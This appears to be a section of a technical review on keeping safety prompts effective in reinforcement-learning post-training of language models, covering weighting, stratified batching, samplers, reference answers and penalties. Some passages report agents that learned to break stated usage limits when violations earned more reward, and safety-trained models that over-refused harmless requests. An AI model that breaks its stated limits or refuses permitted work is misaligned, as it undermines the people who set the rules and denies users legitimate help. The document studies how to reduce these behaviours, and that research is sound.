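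The team compared three formulas for the domain weight, where p_d is the domain's share of the prompts: log(1 + 1/p_d), the square of that logarithm, and 1/p_d. In their unbalanced mixes, the plain logarithm gave a rare domain about 3 times the weight of the common one, and the other two gave it about 9 times. The plain logarithm had the best average accuracy for all three models in the comparison, although most of its lead came from one 1-billion-parameter Llama model. If safety were 5% of a mix with one other domain, the plain logarithm would give it about 18% of the total weight and 1/p_d would give it half.

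The domain weight had little effect by itself. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it changed average accuracy by −0.3, 0.0 and +0.7 points on the three models. The two weights together changed it by +1.6, −0.1 and +1.7 points. The largest gain was on a fourth model, Qwen3-0.6B, whose average rose from 36.5% to 40.9%. When factual questions dominated that model's training, accuracy on classifying film reviews, a rare domain, rose from 57.9% to 82.6%. When mathematics dominated, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 58.9% to 55.2%. Weighting can substantially raise accuracy in a rare domain and sometimes lowers it in the common one, but these results vary too much between models to predict its effect on safety.

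The difficulty weight would be a poor choice for a model that is already mostly safe, because safety prompts with rare failures would lose influence relative to difficult math problems. The weight is roughly 1 divided by the fraction of good answers in the group, so a group of eight answers with one failure gets a weight of about 1.14, while a group with seven failures gets 8.

### Mixing in alignment data or upweighting it

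The most direct comparison on safe behaviour comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on harmful medical advice. Such training can also make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, and they wanted to confine the bad behaviour to medicine. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to do this with.

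Mixing in the alignment examples without extra weight didn't help, and general alignment fell slightly. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model learned the medical task less well. Penalizing changes to the model's output probabilities on the alignment examples gave a better trade-off than weighting.

This was a hard test because the task data taught harmful answers, which conflicted with the safety examples and made some loss on the task almost inevitable. Mathematics or programming data would probably conflict less with safety. The content of the safety examples mattered as well as their weight, since a more diverse safety dataset worked better than the original examples when the team simply mixed it in.

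Azarbal and colleagues describe the failure as overfitting to the alignment examples, and they reproduced it in a toy task. They trained a model to match words and positions to colours, then changed the rule for one category of words, and the model forgot the original rule for most words. Adding examples with one word from another category usually fixed that word but not the rest of its category. With five words, the improvement spread through the category and often beyond it. Weighting the single word more heavily would have given the model no information about the other words.

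### Overfitting and over-refusal

Sampling safety prompts more often can also cause overfitting. When Li, Xu and colleagues raised Romanian to between 20% and 30% of a mix with French, the model overfitted to Romanian before it had finished learning French. They solved this by sampling rare languages heavily at first, then returning to the natural proportions. In an eight-language test, this schedule did as well as constant heavy sampling on the rarer languages and better on the common ones. A safety run could follow the same schedule, but the model's safety behavior would then have the least protection against erosion at the end of training.

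In reinforcement learning, repeating a prompt produces new rollouts but no new requests. With a set of 1,000 safety prompts, training for 1,000 steps takes five passes over the set if each step uses five safety prompts, and 42 passes if each step uses 42. Weighting avoids the extra passes but gives the model fewer rollouts to learn from.

Over-refusal is the more likely problem if the weight goes to the wrong prompts. In a mix like Beam's, with 5% safety prompts and five harmful ones for every harmless one, weighting all safety prompts by 10 raises the harmful prompts' share of the total weight from about 4% to 29% and the harmless prompts' share from 0.8% to 6%. The ratio between them stays at five to one, but the ordinary prompts, which mostly reward useful answers, count for much less. Weighting only the harmful prompts by 10 would make the ratio fifty to one. Beam's over-refusal rose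 even without extra weights. The extra weight would also multiply the safety judge's errors, so false alarms about cautious but useful answers would count ten times as much.

Developers can also use weights to counter over-refusal. In the same mix, a weight of 5 on the harmless safety prompts alone would give them as much total weight as the harmful ones, and would raise the share of all safety prompts in the total weight only from 5% to about 8%.

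## Fixing the number of safety prompts in each batch

Weighting leaves the number of safety prompts in a batch to chance, and in a small batch that number is often zero. A *stratified batch* instead has a fixed number of prompts from each category. To build one, a developer:

1. sorts the prompts into categories, such as mathematics, programming and safety;
2. multiplies the batch size by each category's share of the mix to get its number of prompts;
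3. draws that many prompts at random from each category;
4. shuffles them together and trains as usual.

The number in step 2 is rarely whole. With a safety share of 2% and 64 prompts per batch, it is 1.28, so 72% of batches would get one safety prompt and 28% would get two. The expected gradient is the same as with random batches.

### What a fixed count removes

The law of total variance splits the variance of a random quantity into the average variance within categories and the variance of the category averages. Take the gradient along the safety direction u, with mean m and standard deviation s_s for safety prompts, and m_o and s_o for the others. In a random batch of P prompts, its variance is

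(1/P) · [ f·s_s² + (1 − f)·s_o² + f(1 − f)·(m − m_o)² ]

Stratifying removes the last term, which comes from the varying number of safety prompts. The first two terms remain, because prompts within a category still differ and so do the rollouts for each prompt.

The table shows the share of the variance that stratifying removes when f is 2% and the other prompts are neutral on average. As before, k = s_o/s_s measures how much the other prompts overlap with safety.

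| Mean safety gradient ÷ its standard deviation | k = 1 | k = 0.1 | k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 14% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 40% | 49% |

The first row uses the ratio from the earlier examples, and at that ratio stratifying helps no more than making the batch 1% larger. It helps more if the gradients from safety prompts all point in much the same direction and those from other prompts have little component in that direction. These percentages are the same for every batch size, but the total variance shrinks as batches grow, so stratifying removes four times as much variance with 64 prompts as with 256.

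The idea is older than language models. Zhao and Zhang (2014), in *Accelerating Minibatch Stochastic Gradient Descent using Stratified Sampling*, divided a training set into clusters and drew a set number of examples from each. If cluster i makes up a share π_i of the data and has gradient variance v_i, drawing b_i examples from it and weighting them to keep the average unbiased gives a total variance of

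Σ π_i² · v_i / b_i

The variance is smallest when b_i is proportional to π_i·√v_i, so larger and noisier clusters get more of the batch. Computing every gradient to find the best clusters would take too much computation, so Zhao and Zhang grouped examples with the same label and similar inputs. *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which a cluster contains only copies of one example and therefore adds no variance. Safety prompts are far more varied, ranging from requests about weapons or self-harm to hidden instructions in a web page.

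The rule for choosing b_i also gives safety prompts a smaller share of the batch when failures are rare, because most safety groups then have no gradient and their variance is low. If safety prompts were 2% of the mix and a fifth as noisy as the others, the rule would give them only 0.4% of the batch. This minimizes noise in the overall gradient, which is the wrong goal for someone worried about rare failures.

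### Empty batches

With a safety share of 2%, small random batches often have no safety prompts.

| Prompts per batch | Average number of safety prompts | Batches with none |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.6 | 52% |
| 64 | 1.3 | 27% |
| 128 | 2.6 | 8% |
| 256 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 512 | 10.2 | 0.003% |

Batches with more safety prompts than average offset some of the harm from batches with none. Over 1,000 steps of 64 prompts each, a run draws 1,280 safety prompts on average, with a standard deviation of only 35.

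Uneven batches can still do some harm. With 64 prompts per batch, training goes five or more steps without a safety prompt about once every 1,000 steps, and other tasks can erode safe behaviour during that gap. Adam also moves a parameter more slowly when only some batches give it a gradient. In the ideal case, where only safety prompts affect a parameter and all give it the same gradient, stratifying would make it move about 25% faster with 64 prompts per batch and 9% faster with 256. Noise from rollouts would shrink both gains.

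So fixing the number of safety prompts per batch is worthwhile for small batches, where it adds almost no overhead, but it makes little difference in batches of 256 or more prompts if most of the noise comes from rollouts.

The smaller a category is, the larger a random batch must be to include it reliably. In a mix like the one in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, harmless safety prompts are about 0.8% of the total. They would be missing from 59% of random batches of 64 and 12% of random batches of 256. Since harmful and harmless safety prompts often push the model in opposite directions, it makes sense to fix the number of each separately.

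### Fixed ratios in large training runs

NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on batches of 128 prompts, with a fixed ratio of domains in each batch and 16 rollouts per prompt. Within each domain, the sampler moved from easy prompts to hard ones as training went on. NVIDIA found that this schedule produced steadier learning than random sampling, but both runs had the same domain ratios, so the comparison doesn't show whether fixing the ratios helped.

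*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a similar approach with 256 prompts per step and 21 training environments, including two for safety. One was meant to reduce over-refusal and the other to make the model resist jailbreaks. For the jailbreak environment, NVIDIA attacked an early version of the model with automatically rewritten prompts and kept those that often succeeded. Choosing prompts this way matters as much as the ratio, because a fixed number of safety prompts helps only if the model sometimes fails on them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a batch size of 8,192 with 16 rollouts per prompt. If the batch size counts rollouts, as it does for the two smaller models, each step has 512 prompts, and random variation in the number of safety prompts would hardly matter.

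When a system generates rollouts in parallel and trains on whichever finish first, its batches may not match the chosen ratio. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model on five domains in *Apriel-Reasoner*. In the first 2,928 completed rollouts, tasks about calling software functions made up 20.5% instead of the intended 10%, while logic puzzles made up 5.7% instead of 15%. Short refusals also finish quickly, so safety prompts could be over-represented unless a slow safety judge delays them.

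Pardinas and colleagues correct for this by comparing each domain's target share with its share of the rollouts completed so far, then drawing more prompts from any domain below its target. By step 250, the shares were within about 0.03 percentage points of their targets on average. They didn't train a model without the correction, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

The system in *Maco-RL* (2026) follows a stricter rule. It builds each batch from 32 groups according to a repeating plan, and if one environment hasn't produced enough groups, training waits instead of filling the gap from another. A plan that repeats over several batches can also handle very small shares, such as 2% for safety, which would mean one safety group in about two of every three batches.

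### When filtering changes the mix

Fixing the number of safety prompts in a batch does not fix how many safety groups are informative. DAPO and similar methods drop zero-advantage groups and sample more prompts until the batch is full. Suppose safety prompts are 5% of the mix, the model fails on them 1% of the time, and each group has eight rollouts. The filter drops 92% of the safety groups. If it drops 40% of the other groups, safety groups make up only 0.7% of those that remain. If the failure rate on safety prompts were 50%, they would make up 8%.

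This imbalance would exist without the filter, which discards only groups that have no policy gradient and so leaves the proportions of the informative groups unchanged. Fixing the number of safety prompts before filtering therefore doesn't correct the imbalance. A developer who wants safety prompts to supply 5% of the informative groups has to count those groups after filtering.

In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained agents on household tasks, online shopping and database queries, and 62.9% of the groups had no differences in reward. They compared choosing the 64 groups out of 128 with the most varied rewards overall with choosing the most varied groups within each environment, so that all three environments kept their share. Keeping the shares fixed raised the average success rate from 52.3% to 53.0% for one model and from 56.1% to 57.3% for another. Both models got better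 at the household tasks and slightly worse at shopping.

These differences are small, perhaps because both methods had few informative groups to choose from. If 62.9% of the groups in those runs also had no signal, only about 47 of the 128 were informative, and both methods could keep nearly all of them. All three environments also had equal shares, so the comparison provides little evidence about a category with a 2% or 5% share.

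### The sampler in Multi-Task GRPO

*Multi-Task GRPO*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, provides the most direct test of fixing the mix after filtering. Its method, MT-GRPO, combines a *ratio-preserving sampler* with target shares that change during training. The sampler builds a batch of B groups as follows.

1. Draw a target number of informative groups for each task at random, according to the target shares.
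2. Estimate each task's filtering rate ρ, the fraction of its groups that have no gradient.
3. Multiply each task's chance of being drawn by 1/(1 − ρ), up to a maximum of 5.
4. Draw 3B prompts, generate their rollouts and drop the zero-advantage groups.
5. If some tasks are short of their targets, draw more prompts, mainly from those tasks, for a limited number of rounds.
6. If a task is still short, fill its places with spare groups from other tasks.

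Step 1 sets each batch's targets at random, so the batches aren't strictly stratified. With a target share of 2% and 64 groups, the safety target would still be zero in 27% of batches. The sampler corrects the average mix after filtering, and a developer could also remove the variation between batches by using fixed targets.

The target shares follow each task's progress. After every step, the method computes

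I_j + λ · J_j

for each task j, where J_j is the task's average reward and I_j is how much its GRPO objective has just improved. Tasks with a low total get a larger share. The reward has to be in the formula because the GRPO objective is close to zero both when the model gets everything right and when it gets everything wrong. The improvement term prevents another problem. When the researchers used the reward alone, nearly all the weight went to whichever task was currently worst, and the others got almost no training.

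The main experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three kinds of puzzle: Countdown, Zebra (logic puzzles) and ARC (finding the rule behind a set of examples). The table shows the model's accuracy on its worst task and its average accuracy.

| Training | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| DAPO | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| GRPO with changing shares only | 41.9% | 43.9% |
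| GRPO with the sampler and equal shares | 54.6% | 68.9% |

The full method reached 58.8% on the worst task, 28 points more than GRPO and 6 more than DAPO. DAPO also filters and resamples, so most of the gain over GRPO doesn't depend on preserving ratios. The sampler with equal shares beat DAPO by 2 points on the worst task and nearly 4 on average.

In the researchers' plots, ARC produced no gradient much more often than Zebra. The gap is clearest in the run with changing shares but no sampler, where ARC had an average target share of about 80% but supplied only about 45% of the informative groups. This implies that an ARC prompt was roughly a fifth as likely to be informative as a prompt from the other two tasks, even though each group had 72 rollouts.

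Another comparison removed the ratio rule but kept filtering and resampling. Without the rule, the method set a higher target share for ARC (63% instead of 43%), but ARC supplied a smaller share of the groups (36% instead of 43%), and its accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.4%. The rule kept ARC's actual share at its target, as intended, and had a modest effect on accuracy.

Larger experiments gave similar results. With nine tasks, the full method scored 46.3% on the worst task, 16 points more than GRPO and 6 more than DAPO. But putting that much emphasis on the worst task lowered average accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, science questions and ARC, the full method scored 37.6% on the worst task, compared with 25.0% for DAPO and 15.0% for GRPO.

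The extra sampling made each step about 10% slower than with DAPO. After 80 hours of training on the three puzzles, MT-GRPO was still ahead on the worst task, at 53.6% against 43.2%.

All of these tasks have answers that a program can check, and none concerns safety. *Multi-Task GRPO* does not show how well the method works with less reliable rewards, such as the verdicts of a safety judge.

### Safety prompts that rarely fail

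On ARC, the model still had a lot to learn. A safety category may have a high filtering rate for the opposite reason, because the model already answers almost every prompt safely. Filling a quota of informative groups then takes a lot of compute.

Suppose each batch needs 256 informative groups of eight rollouts, including 13 safety groups, and the filter drops 40% of the non-safety groups. The next table shows how many safety prompts the system has to try.

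| Failure rate on safety prompts | Safety prompts per step | Share of all rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 3% |
| 10% | 23 | 5% |
| 1% | 168 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 1,631 | 80% |

MT-GRPO's limit of 5 in step 3 takes effect when the filtering rate passes 80%, which happens here when the failure rate drops below 2.8%. Extra rounds of sampling can make up some of the shortfall, and other tasks then fill the remaining places. This fallback is sensible, because a system that kept sampling until it had 13 informative safety groups could spend most of its compute generating safe answers.

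The quota does speed up learning per step. With a constant number of informative groups, each halving of a small failure rate takes about the same number of steps, rather than twice as many as the last. But each step needs about twice as many safety rollouts as it did before the last halving, so the number of rollouts per halving still about doubles.

Training also concentrates on the few prompts that the model still often fails. Suppose that out of 1,000 safety prompts, the model fails half the time on 20 and 0.1% of the time on the rest. Those 20 supply 72% of the informative groups. To fill a quota of 13 informative groups, the system would have to try about 470 prompts per step, and each of the 20 would enter training about every second step. Training on them this often is useful if they represent a real weakness, but the model could also overfit to them.

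The problem is worse if the failures are the judge's mistakes. In the earlier example of a judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, two-thirds of the groups whose answers received different rewards had no unsafe answer. Those groups would fill a quota as readily as groups with real failures.

A single quota for all safety prompts can also change the balance between harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose there are five harmful prompts for every harmless one, and the model fails on 1% of rollouts for harmful prompts but wrongly refuses in 20% of rollouts for harmless ones. The harmless prompts would then supply 68% of the informative safety groups. That might be a good way to reduce over-refusal, but developers should choose the balance deliberately by setting separate quotas.

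The changing target shares suit safety poorly without modification. Because a 99% safe rate is much higher than 50% accuracy in mathematics, the reward term would move training away from safety. A developer who finds a 1% failure rate unacceptable would have to compare each task with its own goal or keep the safety share fixed.

Dropping the easy prompts beforehand takes less compute. NVIDIA removed prompts that the starting version of *Nemotron 3 Nano* always got right, and tested the tasks again when progress levelled off. For safety prompts, such a test can easily miss rare failures. A prompt with a 1% failure rate has an 85% chance of producing no failures in 16 rollouts.

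### Strata within a single prompt

*Stratified GRPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the rollouts for a single prompt and changes their advantages. Despite its name, it does not control the number of prompts from each category.

Stratified GRPO trained models to answer questions with a search engine. Rollouts for the same question can use anywhere from no searches to several, and ordinary GRPO compares them all with one average. Stratified GRPO groups the rollouts by number of searches and compares each one mainly with others in its group. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, average accuracy on seven question sets was 41.6%, compared with 33.3% for ordinary GRPO. With the instruction-tuned version of the model, it was 40.5% compared with 29.2%, although ordinary GRPO training had collapsed in that case. The base model learned to make about 2.5 searches per question, compared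 with one under ordinary GRPO.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues describe the difference between a group's average reward and the overall average as a bias, but it also carries information about which kind of rollout works better. With purely stratified advantages, the expected gradient improves the answers within each group but doesn't directly push the model towards the more successful groups.

In safety training, that push can be the entire training signal. Suppose four of eight rollouts refuse a harmful request and four comply. If they are grouped by whether they refuse, the four rewards within each group are equal, so every stratified advantage is zero. The full method mixes in ordinary GRPO advantages, which would restore only part of the signal.

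## Other remedies: reference answers, larger groups and separate training

Weights and fixed counts rely on the signal that safety prompts already produce. When most safety groups are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, developers can instead change where the signal comes from by sampling more rollouts, choosing better prompts, storing earlier rewards, supplying written answers, training safety separately or adding safety penalties to ordinary tasks.

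### More rollouts or better prompts

Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare failure. At a 1% failure rate, a group of 64 is informative 47% of the time, but it uses as much compute as eight groups of eight, which include 0.62 informative groups on average. Either way, the 64 rollouts contain 0.64 failures on average, so larger groups don't produce more failures for the same compute.

A larger group makes the training signal from each failure slightly less noisy. GRPO compares an unsafe answer with the safe ones in its group, and 63 safe answers give a more accurate average than seven. If all answers are equally noisy, this lowers the variance of the comparison by about 11%. The reduction is small because most of the variance comes from the single unsafe answer, and adding safe answers doesn't reduce that part.

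In exchange, the model sees one safety prompt instead of eight. Training may also wait longer, because a group isn't complete until its slowest rollout finishes. In Xu and Ding's simulation of agents, most rollouts took less than 133 seconds, but the group had to wait 508 seconds for the slowest. Larger groups help somewhat with unreliable advantages but do nothing about noise from other prompts or a small update share.

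Choosing prompts on which the model still fails is much more efficient than using larger groups. On a prompt with a 30% failure rate, a group of four responses is informative 75% of the time and needs only a sixteenth as many responses as a group of 64.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, selected prompts this way to train reasoning models. After a supervised warm-up on 100 examples, they sampled several responses to each candidate prompt and had a language model grade them. They defined a prompt's difficulty d as 1 minus its average reward, dropped the easiest tenth, and drew from the rest with weights proportional to

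exp( −(d − d*)² / (2s²) )

where d* and s are the mean and standard deviation of the remaining difficulties. Prompts of middling difficulty therefore entered training most often. With this selection, the reward levelled off during training, even though each group had only four rollouts. With randomly chosen prompts, it never settled.

That comparison used training rewards, so it doesn't show how much safer the selected prompts made the final model. Selection takes extra rollouts before training starts, and it becomes outdated as the model improves. It mainly addresses missing signal, and it favours prompts that often produce failures, so it may drop those that rarely do.

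### Remembering earlier rewards

A baseline that persists across training steps can produce a gradient even when all current rollouts get the same reward. In Single-stream Policy Optimization, Xu and Ding keep two running totals for each prompt, α for successes and β for failures. After each pass-or-fail reward r, they update

α ← ρα + r

β ← ρβ + (1 − r)

and estimate the success rate as v = α / (α + β). The factor ρ makes old rewards fade, and they fade faster if the model has changed a lot since it last answered the prompt. The advantage is r − v, using the value of v from before the update.

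Suppose v is 0.05 and eight new rollouts are all unsafe. GRPO would give them advantages of zero, but here each gets −0.05. The update makes these eight answers less likely, so other answers become more likely. If nearly all the model's possible answers are unsafe, most of the probability these eight lose will likely go to other unsafe answers, and the update includes no example of a safe answer to reinforce.

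When the safe rate is 1% and the baseline v is accurate, safe rollouts supply 99% of the expected gradient. If the model never gives a safe answer, the expected gradient is zero whatever the baseline, and any nonzero advantages only add noise.

Xu and Ding then subtract the batch's average advantage and divide by its standard deviation. If the batch average were −0.10, the unsafe answers above would get positive advantages, so a single update could reinforce them.

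The method is more useful for covering many prompts. A step with 41 safety rollouts can use 41 different prompts instead of five groups of about eight, and a failure contributes to the update even without a safe rollout for the same prompt. In Xu and Ding's mathematics runs, the baseline reduced the variance of the reward signal by almost half. The method helps with both unreliable advantages and noise, but it doesn't increase the safety prompts' share of the update.

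Two features of the method need care in safety training. Like IS-GRPO, it draws prompts with rare failures less often. The weights are proportional to √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, so a prompt with no failures in the eight rollouts that set its initial v is drawn one-eleventh as often as a prompt whose rollouts split evenly between success and failure. It can also train on whichever rollouts finish first. In the simulation, this cut the time to collect 24 rollouts from 486 to 112 seconds, but in safety training it could favour short refusals and discard long unsafe answers.

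### Showing the model a safe answer

If the model rarely produces a safe answer, developers can write one or get it from another model. Chen and colleagues do this in a method called Beacon. For every harmful prompt, they add a supervised term to the GRPO objective:

(1/T) · Σ log π_θ(y*_t | x, y*_<t)

Here y* is a safe reference response of T tokens, including its reasoning, and y*_<t is the part before token t. This term makes the reference more likely even if all eight rollouts are unsafe. It directly addresses the missing signal and gives harmful prompts a larger share of the update.

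Beacon also has three other components. A filter pairs the rollouts with the highest and lowest advantages in each group and keeps the three-quarters of pairs that differ most. The other two components limit over-refusal:

- On harmful prompts, the reward is the safety score alone. On harmless prompts, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of the scores for safety, usefulness and honesty, so a safe but useless refusal scores poorly.
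- A penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour, but only on harmless prompts.

The next table compares Beacon's average errors on the same four tests as before with those of plain GRPO and ThinkSafe. ThinkSafe is a supervised method that supplied the training data and reference answers.

| Model | ThinkSafe | GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.1% | 24.9% | 1.7% |
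| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% | 15.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 29.5% | 24.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 19.1% | 16.1% | 6.3% |

Beacon did best on all four models. The results for Qwen3-8B also held up when human annotators judged the answers, with an average error of 1.9%. This is good evidence that combining references with reinforcement learning works, but it doesn't show how much the references contributed. To find out, Chen and colleagues removed components from the Qwen3-8B version.

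| Components | Safety error | Over-refusal | Safe rollouts on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 5.2% | 10.2% | 24% |
| Filter and references | 2.4% | 14.4% | 50% |
| Filter and over-refusal controls | 4.7% | 1.6% | 50% |
| References and over-refusal controls | 5.4% | 1.4% | 50% |
| All | 1.9% | 1.2% | 51% |

Adding references to the filter more than halved the safety error and doubled the share of safe rollouts, but also increased over-refusal. The version with over-refusal controls but no references also reached 50% safe rollouts. Removing the filter from the full method worsened results slightly more than removing the references did.

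The 2.4% figure is also hard to interpret. An over-refusal rate of 14.4% would alone add 3.6 points to the four-part average in the earlier table, so 2.4% must measure something else. But the full method's 1.9% matches that average, so the rows may not all use the same measure.

The controls for over-refusal look necessary. Removing the separate rewards from the full method raised over-refusal from 1.2% to 7.8%, and removing the penalty on harmless prompts raised it to 6.6%.

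Training on reference answers takes little compute compared with generating eight long rollouts, but someone has to produce and check the answers. The supervised experiments with BeaverTails showed that bad references can make a model less safe. Chen and colleagues trained only on safety data, so they didn't test whether references work as well when safety prompts are a few percent of a larger mix.

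### Training safety separately

Developers can avoid noise from other prompts by training safety in a separate copy of the model, as Reflection did with Beam's safety teacher. Combining the copies afterwards is difficult.

Zhu and colleagues propose Parallel-RL, which trains copies of a model separately and then adds their parameter changes to the original model. They propose this because they had found those changes to be nearly orthogonal. The table shows the average gain over the starting model, in percentage points, on six tests of mathematics, science, logic and programming.

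| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| One model, mixed tasks | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| One model, one task after another | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Adding the separate changes | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Merging with TIES | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Adding the changes, then brief further training | 10.7 | 8.0 |

Merging alone did worse than mixed training, even with TIES, a method that drops small weight changes and resolves conflicts between the signs of the rest. Merging did better only when followed by further training on 5% as many examples as the original training set.

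Zhu and colleagues report that simple addition retained about 95% of the separate models' performance, but that figure includes what the starting model could already do. Addition kept about 71% of the improvement from training for the smaller model and about half for the larger one. This difference matters for safety. If separate training cuts a failure rate from 14% to 7% and merging keeps half of that improvement, the merged model fails 10.5% of the time. That is one and a half times the separate model's failure rate, even though the merged model is safe 96% as often.

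Separate training makes each task's contribution easier to adjust. When Zhu and colleagues left one task's changes out of the smaller merged model, accuracy on that task fell by 7.1 points on average, while accuracy on the others rose by 0.6. If safety worked the same way, a developer could strengthen or weaken its contribution without repeating the training. But none of the tasks concerned safety, and if another task's changes damage the model's safe behaviour, merging provides no gradient to correct the damage.

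Distillation, which Reflection used to combine Beam's two teachers, is an alternative to adding parameters. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well distilled models handle unfamiliar problems. The models reached 96–103% of their teachers' scores on mathematics similar to the training data. On harder competition problems, models distilled from several teachers scored 11.2 points below the model they started from, and models trained with mixed reinforcement learning lost 15.7 points.

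Wang and colleagues didn't test safety in these experiments, but the same pattern would be a serious problem for safety training. A distilled model could match its safety teacher on familiar harmful requests and still be more vulnerable than before to new jailbreaks. Separate training addresses two of the possible causes, because it removes the noise that other prompts add and gives safety its own update. It doesn't help if the safety groups contain no signal, and it requires several training runs and a way to combine them.

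### Removing conflicts between gradients

Another option is to train on everything together but compute the safety and reasoning gradients separately. Sun and colleagues do this to keep safety training from damaging reasoning. If the safety gradient g_s and the reasoning gradient g_r have a negative inner product, they replace g_s with

g_s − ( ⟨g_s, g_r⟩ / |g_r|² ) · g_r

This projection removes the part of the safety gradient that opposes reasoning and leaves the rest unchanged. But the reasoning gradient can still oppose safety. Suppose the two gradients have equal length and a cosine of −0.5. Adding them would move the model half as far along the safety direction as the safety gradient alone would. After the projection, the model would move only a quarter as far. If the reasoning gradient were 1.5 times as long as the safety gradient, progress on safety would stop.

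A developer worried about rare safety prompts might therefore prefer to project the reasoning gradient instead. Sun and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping only the reasoning examples whose gradients conflict least with safety.

The full scheme improved both kinds of ability in a 7-billion-parameter model. The model scored 93.1% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 90.6% without the scheme. It responded safely to 98.4% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 97.2%, a difference of only three of the 250 prompts. The improvement was larger on a test that also checks the safety of the model's reasoning, where it scored 78.0 compared with 68.7.

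These methods address systematic conflicts between tasks, but they can't create signal in uninformative groups. They also require extra gradient calculations at every step, although Sun and colleagues describe the overhead as small.

Over-refusal remained a problem. The starting model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts on average across three test sets. The safety-trained model refused 47.7% when its training included no harmless safety prompts. Including them reduced the refusal rate to 22.3%, while the average safety score fell from 99.0% to 96.1%.

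### Penalizing violations in ordinary tasks

Some kinds of safety can be trained without separate prompts. An agent that schedules jobs or repairs software can break rules while doing ordinary work. If the training system subtracts a penalty from the reward each time the agent breaks a rule, every such task also trains safety.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. In one task, the agent completed computing jobs using its own machines and a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions stated the limit, but the software allowed the agent to exceed it, and doing so could earn more reward than any rule-abiding strategy. Shen trained one model on the task reward alone. For another, the reward was

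R_task − λ · I

where I is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point and 0 otherwise, and the penalty λ was 1. For the best strategy to be a rule-abiding one, λ must be larger than the reward advantage of the best violation.

| Result with limited requests | Starting model | Task reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
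| Work completed (1 = all) | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The penalized model completed less work than the one trained on task reward alone, mainly because it gave up work that required breaking the limit. When the instructions allowed more requests, it used them and completed 0.97 of the work, compared with 0.83 for the starting model. So it had learned to follow the limit in force rather than to avoid the service.

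Penalties in ordinary tasks can greatly increase the safety signal. In the earlier example with 256 prompts per step, a 2% safety share and a 1% failure rate gave 0.4 informative safety groups per step. If every prompt tested safety, there would be about 20. The penalty also counteracts any incentive the task reward creates for violations, which larger batches can't do.

That second effect seems important. In another experiment, Shen used only the task reward and made violations profitable in 25% of the training tasks. After 128 updates, the model committed profitable violations in 97.9% of its attempts at the restricted version of the task. Each update averaged two tasks and 16 rollouts, so a quarter of the tasks was enough to teach the behaviour even with very small batches, but the other tasks may have helped because they also rewarded heavy use of the service.

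The penalized model also followed the rules more often on 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the rules for evidence changed partway through. It completed 89.1% of attempts without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on task reward alone. Adding the penalty after a model had learned to break rules reduced violations but didn't eliminate them.

The main limitation is that the system has to recognize violations. Software can count service requests or check whether an approval is out of date, but it can't reliably judge every harmful answer. If another model judges the answers, its false alarms will affect ordinary tasks too. Penalties for breaking a request limit also don't directly teach a model how to respond to someone asking for help with a weapon, so developers would still need separate prompts for harms that rarely arise in ordinary work.
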